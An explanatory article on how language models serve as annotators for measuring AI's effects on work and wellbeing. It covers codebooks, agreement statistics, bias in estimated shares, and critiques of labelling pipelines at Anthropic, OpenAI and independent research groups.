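# Language models as measurement instruments for monitoring AI's societal effects

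## What does it mean to measure with a language model?

Monitoring the societal effects of artificial intelligence means estimating how AI affects work, politics, wellbeing and public safety, and tracking those estimates over time. Some of the evidence comes from surveys, payroll records and experiments. A growing share comes from text, such as conversations between people and chatbots, descriptions of the tasks that make up a job, and news reports of accidents and misuse. Until recently, people turned this text into numbers by sorting it into a list of categories. Since 2023, large language models have increasingly done this work. These are the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, and they learn from an enormous body of writing to predict how a text will continue.

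Annotation, or labelling, means assigning each text or item to a category or score according to written rules. A rater is the person or model that assigns the labels. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue that annotation is a form of measurement and should get the same scrutiny as measurement in other fields. They reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers, and they argue that annotation teams rely too heavily on agreement between raters. Agreement is easy to compute, but two raters can agree because they misread the instructions in the same way.

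### From an idea to a percentage

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, studied whether people hand tasks over to AI (automation) or work on them together with it (augmentation). The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and they had Claude sort one million Claude conversations from a single week in December 2024. They found 43% automation and 57% augmentation. Those figures depend on several decisions, most of which could reasonably have been made differently.

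The first concerns the construct, meaning the thing one wants to measure. Here it is "automation", which economists understand as technology substituting for human labour. A chat transcript shows only somebody typing requests and getting replies, so researchers write a codebook, a set of definitions and rules for raters, to decide what counts as automation. Handa and colleagues defined five patterns of use. Two count as automation. In "Directive" conversations the person delegates a whole task with minimal interaction, and in "Feedback Loop" conversations the person mostly relays results from outside, for instance by pasting each new error message from a program back into the chat. The other three, refining a draft together, asking for an explanation and having one's own work checked, count as augmentation. Classing "Feedback Loop" as automation is a judgement call, since ten rounds of debugging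 is not obviously minimal involvement. Counting it as augmentation would give a lower automation figure from the same labels.

Political scientists have dealt with this problem for decades. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) gives the example of "protest". The Crowd Counting Consortium, which tracks demonstrations in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue. CAMEO, a widely known scheme for coding political events, excludes them from its protest category. A good codebook therefore gives each category a label, a short definition, clarifications, exclusions, and examples of what does and does not count. Halterman and Keith worry that a language model given the full codebook may still apply the notion of "protest" it learned in training.

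Researchers give the model the codebook in a prompt, the text that instructs it. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reproduces a short one, which has the model label a message 1 if it is probably part of somebody's work and 0 if it probably is not, and includes one example of each ("rewrite this HR complaint", "does ice reduce pimples?"). Handa and colleagues wrote a longer prompt that defines the five patterns, has the model write a few sentences of reasoning before its answer, and allows the answer "None" when the conversation contains too little information to decide.

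The model then processes the prompt together with one conversation and produces a label. It computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment and outputs a likely one (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026, *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*), which may not be the correct label. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice, so the same conversation can receive different labels on different runs. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) therefore defines a machine coder as the combination of a specific model version, a prompt and a set of sampling settings. Strictly speaking, changing any of the three creates a new coder, so the name "Claude" or "GPT" alone does not identify one.

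The last step is to calculate a share, trend or regression result from the labels. This result is a downstream estimate, and it is usually the only part that reaches a newspaper or a ministry. It still depends on choices, such as which conversations to count. The two shares that Handa and colleagues report add up to 100%, so they evidently exclude conversations labeled "None", and the 43% describes only the conversations in which Claude could find a pattern.

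### Why models took over from people

Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, points out that hand coding is slow and expensive, and that human coders get tired and have their own biases. Older software could do some of the coding, but only after people had labelled a large set of examples to train it for each task. A language model needs only instructions in ordinary language, much like those a researcher would give a new assistant.

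In spring 2023, *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) made measuring with a language model respectable. Trained political science students, crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, used the same codebook to label 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them from an earlier project on how platforms moderate content. The tasks included judging whether a text concerned content moderation, what position it took and how it framed the issue. Measured against the students' labels, ChatGPT's accuracy was on average about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers'. Each ChatGPT label cost less than a third of a cent, about one-thirtieth of the price of a crowd worker's label.

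The comparison was narrower than the headline suggests. It compared ChatGPT with crowd workers, used the trained students as the standard, and counted accuracy only on texts where two students had agreed, which removes the hard cases. Coding text with language models has since become much cheaper. Haman found that several current models can code 50,000 short posts for a few dollars and that GPT-3.5 Turbo now trails far behind the best low-cost models.

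Besides price, there are other reasons to have a model read chatbot conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which describes the system Handa and colleagues later used, explains why Anthropic built it. People tell chatbots private things, reading other people's chats all day is repetitive and sometimes distressing, and users send millions of messages a day, more than any team could read. Clio has a model extract the topic of each conversation, groups similar ones, and shows analysts only summaries of groups above a minimum size. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. OpenAI's researchers work in a similar way. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) relied on an automated pipeline designed to protect privacy, and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) ran classifiers over users' conversations without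 human review. In *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a classifier sorted 8.7 million workplace messages by task, and no researcher manually reviewed individual messages.

Privacy is one of the best arguments for having a model label chats, but if nobody may read the chats, nobody can easily check the labels. Anthropic's policy let Handa and colleagues look at conversations on which users had submitted feedback, so they drew their validation sample from those, while acknowledging that such conversations probably differ from ordinary use.

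### Reliable, valid, or neither

To check a language model's labels, researchers compare them with reference labels, which trained people assign and researchers treat as the standard. Reference labels only approximate the truth, sometimes poorly. In a study by Gilardi and colleagues, trained students agreed with each other only 79% of the time.

Reliability is how consistently repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same answer. Validity is how well the labels capture the construct. Language models tend to be reliable, but this does not show that their labels are valid. In the 2023 experiment, two runs of ChatGPT at a low temperature matched each other on 97% of texts, averaged over the tasks, against 56% for pairs of crowd workers. Yet on one yes-or-no task, whether a tweet from January 2023 concerned content moderation, ChatGPT's accuracy was 59%. It kept mislabelling tweets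 about the suspension of particular users, a case for which the instructions gave no example. Agreement between two runs of one model is also weaker evidence of validity than agreement between two people, because the people reach their answers separately, while rerunning the model is closer to asking the same person twice.

*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) used 348 submissions to the European Commission's consultation on AI regulation, all from respondents who had also filled in a questionnaire. A Qwen model scored each text five times, from 0 to 5, on concern about safety, about rights and about explainability. The five runs were almost identical, with an intraclass correlation above 0.99 (1 means perfect consistency). But the correlation between the scores and the same respondents' questionnaire answers was 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explainability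 and 0.18 for rights, and more runs would not have revealed this mismatch. The questionnaire is also an imperfect measure of concern. It asked how concerned respondents were, while the texts show how much concern they chose to display to a regulator, and business associations displayed more than they reported. The scores may therefore be a fair measure of public positioning, but they are close to useless as a measure of the concern respondents report.

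Errors can be random, scattering labels unpredictably around the right answer, or systematic, pushing them consistently in one direction. Fang and colleagues give an example of systematic error. A model and human experts each scored ten conversations in which students set themselves study goals, rating how specific the goal was from 0 to 2. The model scored seven conversations one point higher than the experts did and the other three the same, so its average was 1.7 and theirs was 1.0. Its written reasoning suggested that it was also crediting goals for being measurable and actionable, which are different constructs. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.22 to 0.89 after several rounds of rewriting the prompt.

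### One table, worked through

Suppose a model and a trained person each label the same 1,000 conversations as "automated" or "not automated", with these invented results:

| | Human: automated | Human: not automated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: automated | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Model: not automated | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

They agree on 400 + 450 conversations, or 85%. Some of that agreement would arise by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

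$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement one would expect if both raters assigned labels at their usual rates without looking at the conversations. The model labels 50% of the conversations "automated" and the human labels 45%, so by chance both would choose "automated" in 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5% of cases and "not automated" in 0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5%. That makes $p_e$ 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it works with any number of raters, ordered scales and missing data.

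Social scientists commonly regard a kappa of 0.70 as respectable, but here the model reports that 50% of conversations are automated and the human finds 45%. Neither the 85% agreement nor the kappa reveals this gap, because both mainly reflect the number of disagreements, while the error in the total depends on their direction. If the 150 disagreements had split evenly, 75 each way, kappa would still be 0.70 and the model's total would match the human's 45%. If all 150 had been conversations that only the model called automated, kappa would be slightly higher, at 0.71, but the model would report 60%.

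Two other numbers do carry the direction. Sensitivity is the proportion of truly automated conversations that the model catches, taking the human labels as the truth: 400 of 450, or 89%. Specificity is the proportion of the others that it correctly leaves out: 450 of 550, or 82%. Together they determine what the model will report:

$$\text{reported share} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true share} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true share})$$

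With a true share of 45%, this gives 40% + 10% = 50%. The size of the bias depends on the true share as well as the model's error rates. With the same two error rates, a true share of 20% would be measured as 32%, and a true share of 80% as 75%, so a real rise of 60 points would look like a rise of about 42. Even purely random errors do not cancel out in a share. A rater who gets one label in ten wrong, regardless of category, turns a true 20% into 26%, because there are more conversations outside the category to mislabel than inside it.

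Increasing the sample from a thousand conversations to a million reduces the sampling margin of error from about three percentage points to a tenth of one, but leaves the five-point bias unchanged. Having people code a sample as well makes it possible to correct the bias, because their labels can be used to estimate the model's sensitivity and specificity.

The same arithmetic applies to the 43%. Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand and judged Claude's label the best available in 90.7% of them, a good score. They do not report the direction of the other 14 errors. If all 14 had confused automation with augmentation in the same direction, the true share could be as low as 34% or as high as 52%. The actual error in the share is probably much smaller, because some mislabels will not have confused the two categories and others will have offset each other, but the accuracy figure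 alone is not enough to determine its size. It also doesn't establish that the labels are a valid measure of automation. As Handa and colleagues note, a user may rework Claude's answer elsewhere, so a conversation that looks like automation may not be.

### An instrument that changes with its object

Survey questions and human coders also have flaws, and statisticians know a good deal about handling them. Using a language model to measure AI's effects is peculiar because the instrument belongs to the technology under study, as when Claude sorted users' conversations with Claude. The company that makes Claude also holds the data and runs the rater, and outsiders cannot repeat the labelling because they are not allowed to see the chats.

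The instrument can also change over time. Fang and colleagues warn that companies may change the models they host without notice, and that older versions can be hard to recover. Annotator drift is a change in the labels given to the same material because the labelling model, or the service that runs it, has changed. Improvements to the model can cause drift too, and Handa and colleagues expect classification to improve as models do. In the table's example, suppose that next year's model makes no mistakes while people go on using AI exactly as before. The published share of automated conversations would drop from 50% to 45%, and anyone following the series would wrongly conclude that automation had declined. In practice, people's use of AI would change too, because the same release that improves the labelling also changes which tasks users can hand over to the model.

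## Which figures about AI's effects rest on labels made by language models?

Some published figures about AI use are counts of traffic and involve no labelling. OpenAI ranks countries by the number of ChatGPT messages per person. Anthropic (2026), in a January report on what it calls "economic primitives", divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. Figures about what people use AI for, how they use it, or whether it works depend on labels. These include most of the figures people quote: the share of ChatGPT messages related to work, the share of Claude conversations that automate a task, the proportion of occupations that AI has reached, the number of people who confide in a chatbot, and the number of AI incidents in a given month.

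### From a chat to an occupation

The paper by Handa and colleagues began the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The researchers split conversations into automation and augmentation, and also worked out which occupations' tasks people bring to Claude. The second labelling job is much harder because it uses O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, as its codebook. O*NET has nearly 20,000 task entries, too many for Claude to process in one prompt.

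Handa and colleagues arranged 19,530 O*NET tasks in a tree, with 474 broader tasks above them and 12 at the top. To build it, they converted each task description into a list of numbers that places similar descriptions close together, and used these to form groups of about 40 tasks. Claude then proposed broader tasks for each group and sorted the originals under them. A small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, screens each conversation by answering whether it could "possibly involve an occupational task". If the answer is yes, Claude picks the best-fitting task at the top of the tree, then the best match at each level below, ending with a single O*NET task. When O*NET lists that task under several occupations, the researchers divide the conversation equally among them.

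The word "possibly" makes the screen broad. Of the conversations that passed, Claude classified 23% as not work, and most of those still matched an occupational task. For example, planning one's own meals is counted under dietitians, and planning a holiday under travel agents. Handa and colleagues are clear that the label describes the task and not the user's job, but a reader who sees "dietitians" in a chart of AI use will probably think the users are dietitians.

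Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand and found the label acceptable in 95.3% of cases at the top of the tree, 91.3% in the middle and 86% at the bottom. They also calculated the same figures by having Claude label whole clusters of similar conversations instead of single ones. The two methods ranked broad occupational categories almost identically (a rank correlation of at least 0.95), but the correlation fell as low as 0.58 for single occupations and 0.22 for single tasks. They attribute much of this disagreement to near-duplicate tasks in O*NET, such as two differently worded entries for finding faults in computer systems, and to conversations that involve several tasks.

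That explanation is plausible, but one of the paper's main results depends on the less reliable task labels. The paper reports that about 36% of occupations show AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and it counts a task as used once 15 conversations from at least five accounts carry its label. Fewer than a fifth of all O*NET tasks showed any use, and wrong labels presumably concentrate on popular tasks, which limits how many tasks they add. But 15 wrong labels can be enough to add one, and at a 14% error rate a million conversations would include 140,000 with the wrong task. Spread evenly, those would be enough to push more than 9,000 tasks past the threshold. The count also grows with the sample, because doubling the number of conversations would bring more rare tasks up to 15. So the 36% holds for that sample size and threshold, whereas the finding that computer and mathematical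 occupations account for 37.2% of conversations is much more reliable.

When Claude classifies conversations as automation or augmentation, it rarely chooses "None", although its instructions are to use that label liberally. Anthropic's January 2026 report gives the shares for January 2025 as 56% augmentation and 41% automation. The total now apparently includes unmatched conversations, which would make up the remaining share of about 3%. In November 2025 their share was again 3.0%. Claude therefore assigns a pattern to nearly every conversation, presumably including many in which someone asked one question and left.

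Anthropic's description of the categories has also become looser. A later 2026 edition illustrates the feedback loop, which counts as automation, with a user who has Claude edit an email and then asks for a more casual version. The original codebook reserved the feedback loop for relaying things like error messages, so under it this example is closer to "Task Iteration", which counts as augmentation. Claude may still be using the old definition, since the example appears in the report's text and not in a prompt. But readers of the two reports will understand "automation" differently, and the newer report relies heavily on the measure. It links the chats of about 9,700 survey respondents to their answers and finds that people with a larger share of automated sessions are more optimistic about their pay and job prospects.

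The same edition has better evidence that some of the labels track real behavior. Anthropic now samples conversations continuously, whereas earlier reports drew on a single week. Personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on 16 April. Researchers can check labels against known events without reading any chats, and a classifier that was guessing would fail the check. But the check only tests changes over time. If Claude mistook one work chat in ten for a personal one every day of the week, the weekend rise would look much the same.

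### Success, as rated by Claude

Anthropic's January 2026 "primitives" are basic measures that it wants economists to build on. For each transcript, Claude estimates how long a competent professional would need to do the task without AI, how long the user needed with it, whether the user could have managed alone, and how many years of schooling are needed to understand the prompt and the reply. It also labels the conversation as work, coursework or personal, scores from 1 to 5 how much decision-making the user left to Claude, and records whether Claude completed the task. Claude rated 67% of conversations on its consumer app as successful, compared with 49% of records from the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software.

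This success rate comes from Claude rating its own work using only the transcript. The transcript does not show whether the code ran or the essay got a decent mark, and a conversation can look successful because the user was happy with a wrong answer. The API records contain even less evidence, since each is one prompt and one reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. Anthropic suggests that the consumer app's rate may be higher because users can clarify and correct over several turns. That may be so, but the app transcripts also include users' reactions, which the API records lack, and this difference could produce a gap by itself.

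Anthropic tested the classifiers for the consumer app against one human researcher on a small set of transcripts that users had submitted as feedback. It tested those for the API on a mix of internal and synthetic data. It rewrote or discarded classifiers that did badly, and found that a simple question about task success matched human ratings better than an elaborate one. Its description of this process includes no agreement figures. Anthropic claims only that the measures are "directionally accurate" and warns against treating any of them as exact. Feedback chats seem a particularly poor sample for testing judgments of success, because people are probably most inclined to send feedback when an answer is very good or very bad, which makes success easy to judge.

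Directional accuracy is enough for ranking tasks. If Claude's estimates of schooling were all two years too low, the order would still be right, and Anthropic does find that the estimates rise with the share of an occupation's workers who hold a degree. Calculations that use the figures as quantities need the sizes to be right too. Anthropic weights each occupation's tasks by Claude's success rate to get a new measure of job exposure, and it offers the primitives as a basis for revising estimates of Claude's macroeconomic impact. Claude estimates that the average task takes 3.1 hours without AI and about 15 minutes with it, a ratio of roughly 12. If the 3.1 hours is a third too high, the ratio is about 9. Anthropic cites a correlation between Claude's time estimates and the real duration of software tasks, but that correlation would be just as strong if every estimate were a third too high.

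The schooling measure has a similar problem. Across countries, and across US states, the schooling needed to understand people's prompts correlates above 0.92 with the schooling needed to understand Claude's replies. Anthropic concludes that Claude answers people at the level at which they write, and that countries with better-educated populations may therefore gain more from AI. That may be true, but Claude supplies both scores. If a technical subject biases Claude towards a high score for the prompt, it will do the same for the reply, so some of the correlation could come from the rater. Having people or a different model score either the prompts or the replies would help to settle this.

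### Work and everything else on ChatGPT

OpenAI's figures come from a different pipeline. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues randomly sampled messages sent on consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025 and ran five classifiers on them. Three recorded whether a message was related to work, which of 24 topics it concerned, and which of 333 work activities, mostly from O*NET, it matched. The other two recorded whether the user was asking for information, wanted something done or was expressing themselves ("Asking", "Doing" and "Expressing"), and how well the interaction was going. The best-known result is that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total.

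Chatterji and colleagues label single messages, with the ten before them as context, because some people keep one long conversation that covers many subjects. Anthropic labels whole conversations. In OpenAI's shares, a chat with forty messages therefore counts forty times as much as a chat with one, while in Anthropic's the two count equally.

Chatterji and colleagues' main study drew on 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. No researcher read those users' messages, so the team checked the model's labels on 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who let researchers keep the transcripts in return for free access to chatbots. The human coders agreed only moderately with each other about the topic (a kappa of 0.46) and barely more than chance about the quality of the interaction (0.13). When people can't agree whether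 an exchange went well, there is no settled answer to check the model's labels against, so any trend in interaction quality deserves very little weight.

WildChat's users also behave differently from ChatGPT's. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* applies OpenAI's categories to 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia. Most were labelled as work and most as "Doing", while in OpenAI's own data only about 27% of messages are work and "Asking" is the most common category. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since the Australian team describes work as including academic activity, whereas OpenAI's prompt refers to work or employment. The rest probably reflects who signs up for WildChat. A classifier that gets the work share about right on WildChat could still be several points off on ChatGPT's real traffic, where the true share is different.

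Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, who work outside the AI companies, tested these classifiers on real ChatGPT histories in *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026). They recruited 1,252 people through Clickworker, a site for paid online micro-tasks, who exported their full ChatGPT histories, 202,590 conversations in total. A script on the participants' own computers removed names and contact details before the upload. The researchers ran the companies' published prompts on GPT-5-mini, and one researcher labelled 194 conversations without seeing the model's labels. Agreement between the researcher and the model, measured by kappa, was 0.82 for Anthropic's question about work, coursework and personal use, and 0.55 for OpenAI's "Asking", "Doing" and "Expressing" categories.

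Most of the problems were with the "Expressing" label. The model caught 78% of the conversations that the human reader considered expressive, but the reader agreed with only 35% of the model's expressive labels. The rest were mostly requests that included a personal story, such as a list of symptoms followed by a question about what a newly prescribed medicine does. By the end of the period the model put about a fifth of conversations in this category, up from a few percent, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat that fifth as an upper bound. The 78% and 35% rates imply a true share nearer 9% (20% × 0.35 / 0.78), though both are rough because they come from only 194 conversations. The increase may mean that people are turning to ChatGPT for emotional reasons more often, or that they have learned that explaining their situation gets them a better answer. Somebody worried about dependence on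 chatbots would need to know which, but the label doesn't distinguish between the two.

The published work shares in these studies are 46% of conversations on Claude's consumer app, 27% of ChatGPT messages and 20.8% of the donated conversations. The studies measured work differently: the ChatGPT figure counts messages rather than conversations, and Anthropic's prompt, unlike OpenAI's, has a separate category for coursework. Claude may also be used more for professional work.

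OpenAI has since turned its study into a running series. *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. The data exclude company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and OpenAI says they probably underrepresent business and technical use as a result. The exclusion of company accounts also affects the trend. When an employer buys company accounts for its staff, their work messages leave the data but their personal messages stay, so the measured share of work use falls even if they use AI at work as much as before.

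### Emotional reliance and loss of autonomy

In April 2025 Anthropic analysed 4,459,238 Claude conversations to find out how often people come to Claude for emotional reasons. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku first removed conversations whose main purpose was to produce content. It then tagged the rest with any labels that fit from counselling, coaching, interpersonal advice, romantic roleplay, sexual roleplay and companionship. It also answered separate questions about whether Claude had resisted a request and whether Claude had referred the user to a professional. For conversations with at least six user messages, Anthropic used another prompt to have it score the tone of the first three and the last three on a five-point scale.

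The researchers' definition of an emotional conversation largely determines how common such conversations appear to be. They screen content because an early pilot turned up many requests for things like advertisements for coaching businesses, which mention wellbeing but aren't about anyone's own. Excluding those was clearly right, but other exclusions are more debatable. To test coverage, Anthropic had Claude judge separately which conversations mattered emotionally to the user, and the categories caught 86% of them. The remaining 14% often involved medical questions, dream interpretation or poetry, which Anthropic deliberately leaves out as information-seeking. The figures may therefore omit someone who asks Claude about a frightening diagnosis, though many people would say that person was relying on Claude.

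Anthropic ran two pilots on WildChat, revising the classifiers' definitions and prompts until humans and Claude agreed more than 80% of the time. Stopping once a target is met inflates the final pilot score, but three raters then checked the classifiers on different conversations. They labelled 11 conversations, settled their disagreements, and then labelled 100 from users who had agreed to share data, for instance by submitting feedback. Humans and Claude agreed 93.9% of the time on the content screen, 89.8% on whether Claude had pushed back, and 84.3% on the type of conversation.

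These are raw percentages, not corrected for chance, and they are hard to interpret for anything uncommon. If only 5% of conversations contained pushback, a model that always answered "no" would agree with the humans 95% of the time but miss every case.

Anthropic also checked the tone scores against public test sets. Claude matched the reference labels on 92.4% of film reviews, which were labeled positive or negative, and on 67.6% of tweets, which could also be labeled neutral. Anthropic attributed most of the mismatches to the fact that its scores measure how people express themselves, while the test labels measure what they think of the subject. The main finding was that supportive conversations end slightly more positively than they begin. Some of that rise could be politeness, since many people say thank you at the end of a conversation. The scores were not meant to show whether people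 felt better the next day.

OpenAI's study *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* used a model to answer short questions about conversations with yes, no or unsure, such as whether the user shares personal problems, whether the user trusts the chatbot to provide support, and whether the chatbot claims to be sentient. The model judged only the last message, with the earlier ones as context. The prompt excluded fiction that the user was writing and allowed a "no" when a message was too short to judge. The rule about short messages makes sense for any single message, but people often write to a companion chatbot in very short messages, so it probably lowers the count for the kind of use the study was looking for.

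Effects on users' autonomy are even harder to see in a transcript. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used the same privacy-preserving approach on 1.5 million Claude conversations to look for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and they describe these as cases of disempowerment "potential" because nobody knows what the users did afterwards. When rates are this low, false positives can greatly distort the estimate. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless conversations would produce a rate of 0.1% even if there were no real cases. OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in acute distress have the same problem.

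### Incidents in the news

Trackers of AI incidents apply the same method to news reports. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news articles and uses language models to identify which describe an incident, in which an AI system contributed to actual harm, and which describe a hazard, in which it plausibly could have. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify incidents by type of risk and severity of harm. It takes them from the AI Incident Database, a public archive that accepts submissions from anyone and has human editors.

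People decide which incidents enter MIT's archive, so a model error there puts an incident in the wrong category but doesn't change the total. In the OECD's case, the model's decisions affect the total. Neither total includes incidents that no journalist reported, and a rising count may reflect more harm or only more newspapers assigning reporters to cover AI. But the news reports are public, so anyone who doubts a label can read the article, and a researcher could relabel the whole collection with another model.

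### What privacy protection costs

Both companies keep individuals out of their published results. In the Economic Index, Handa and colleagues drop any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. Chatterji and colleagues report nothing for groups of fewer than 100 users, and they matched messages to users' occupations in a secure system where the researchers never saw an individual's record. Minimum counts like these remove rare uses first, including some that governments would most like to know about.

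Outsiders can work only with published totals. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) provides totals that anyone can download and reuse, and Anthropic publishes shares by task and by country. These allow some reanalysis. For example, Anthropic reports all five patterns of use separately, so anyone who thinks "Feedback Loop" belongs under augmentation can move it there. But outsiders can't divide a category, try a different definition or find out in which direction the labels err. The companies' own researchers are only somewhat better off, because they test their classifiers on substitutes (feedback chats, WildChat, synthetic transcripts) and have to assume that the error rates carry over to the conversations they measure.

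The donated histories show some of what the totals hide. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella grouped the conversations in each country by similarity, without a fixed list of categories. Advice on earning money online was one of the five largest groups in India and Pakistan, current affairs was the second largest in Nigeria, and religious questions were prominent in Nigeria and Pakistan. OpenAI's 24 categories fold most of this into headings like "Practical Guidance". The researchers are releasing the label for every conversation and will give academics controlled access to the chats themselves. The sample is unusual, since two-thirds are men and all do paid micro-tasks and were willing to sell their chat history. Still, this is the only one of these ChatGPT studies in which an outsider could use real users' histories to check the label on a particular conversation.

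The pipelines that label chats compare as follows.

| Pipeline | What it tries to measure | Rater | Human check | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Index, Handa and colleagues | Occupational tasks; automation or augmentation | Claude | 150 feedback chats for each of two checks | Shares by task; prompts |
| Primitives, Anthropic | Task length, schooling, purpose, autonomy, success | Claude | One researcher, a small set of feedback chats; internal and synthetic data for the API | Totals by task and country; prompts |
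| ChatGPT usage, Chatterji and colleagues | Work, topic, intent, work activity, interaction quality | A GPT model | 149 WildChat conversations | Totals; most prompts |
| Emotional use of Claude, Anthropic | Support, advice, companionship, change of tone | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Three raters, 100 chats from users who shared data | Shares; prompts |
| Donated ChatGPT histories, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Purpose, topic, intent | GPT-5-mini | One author, 194 conversations | A label for every chat; controlled access to the chats |
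| WildChat in Australia, *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* | Work, topic, intent, local subjects | A language model | 100 conversations, for local subjects | The chats themselves |

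## How closely do the labels match human judgement?

Anthropic and OpenAI checked their classifiers on 100 to 150 chats at a time, which is too few to show how well language models label text in general. Social scientists have run larger comparisons, mostly on political texts, and the results vary widely. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, beat political scientists on one task, but on another, about 97% of the texts it put in the target category did not belong there.

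### Results in the models' favour

Törnberg gave GPT-4 500 tweets by US politicians, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, and had it guess each author's party. It was right 93.4% of the time. Three researchers with doctorates in political science or a related field got the same instructions. They were right 83% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 86% of the time. A politician's party is a matter of record, so the comparison doesn't rely on human labels as the standard, and a model could score higher than people.

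Some of GPT-4's correct answers took a fair amount of political knowledge. One tweet marked Down Syndrome Awareness Month, and two of the three experts and eight of ten crowd workers thought a Democrat had written it. GPT-4 correctly answered Republican, and its explanation connected such messages with opposition to abortion. Its accuracy was lower in the other ten countries tested, though still higher than the older software's. Most labelling involves applying a researcher's definition, which is different from guessing a fact about an author.

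When there is no record to check labels against, a sensible standard is how much two teams of people differ. In *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026) used the messages participants had sent one another in three published experiments on coordination, trust and bargaining. Three research assistants and three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat) recoded the messages from the same materials, with a majority vote deciding each label. The average kappa over 16 categories was 0.750 between the models and the assistants, and 0.682 between the assistants and the original coding.

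The original coders had worked from different instructions, which probably lowered the second figure and made the test easier for the models to pass. Baranski and colleagues therefore also made a better comparison, between individual coders who had used the same materials. An assistant and a model agreed about as well (0.681) as two assistants did (0.668), so the models still passed.

One serious failure doesn't show up in the averages. In the bargaining experiment, three players divided a sum of money by majority vote. One category covered talk of a deal between two players that excluded the third. The assistants found such talk in 40% of conversations and the models in 20.5%. The models often missed it because players had developed their own shorthand, such as "50-50 me you?", which the assistants understood. Giving the models clear examples or having them rewrite their own instructions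 barely helped. Explaining the shorthand in the prompt raised the models' figure to 43.1%.

Somebody had to read the conversations to discover this. Baranski and colleagues calculate that hand-coding a random tenth of the data would almost always have exposed the problem. A company whose researchers aren't allowed to read its users' chats can't check them this way, and those users presumably have their own shorthand.

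*GPT as a Measurement Tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026) makes the most favourable claim. It tested GPT on more than 1,000 tasks that people had already labelled and found the model "generally indistinguishable from human evaluators". Asirvatham works at OpenAI, which supported the research. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), an independent paper covering 14 political science studies, reaches a similar conclusion for recent models.

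### Answers the model could not have seen

Many tests of labelling use public benchmarks, which are published collections of items with their correct answers. Language models learn from text gathered across the web, so a benchmark may end up in the training data, and a model may then recall an answer when it appears to be making a judgement. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how this can happen in initial training, in later fine-tuning and after release. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that one open training collection contained 58.2% of the items in the Winograd Schema Challenge, a well-known test of common sense, and another contained about 30%. Earlier research had found that accuracy dropped significantly when researchers minimised the overlap.

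If a model has memorised the answers to 30% of the test items and gets 80% of the rest right, it scores 86%, but it will score 80% on new material. The tweets Törnberg used were public, so GPT-4's training data may have included some of them with the politicians' names attached. Fang and colleagues advise researchers not to publish their texts and labels until they have finished testing.

Benchmarks can also overstate models' accuracy by leaving out the hard cases. Haman tested cheap models on 1,000 invented social media posts about research papers. Two leading models wrote the posts, and Haman kept only those that these two and a third leading model labelled the same way. The best cheap models matched those labels 97–99% of the time, though Haman notes that this measures performance on clear cases. Even on these, the 59 models tested identified only 52% of the sarcastic posts on average,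 compared with more than 93% in every other category.

Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, tried to avoid contamination by using 27 labelling tasks from recently published social science articles whose data was stored in password-protected archives or came directly from the researchers who wrote them. GPT-4 may have seen some of the texts, such as political speeches, but it is unlikely to have seen the labels. For each task, they had GPT-4 label 1,000 texts not used to develop the prompt and compared the results with the human labels from the original study.

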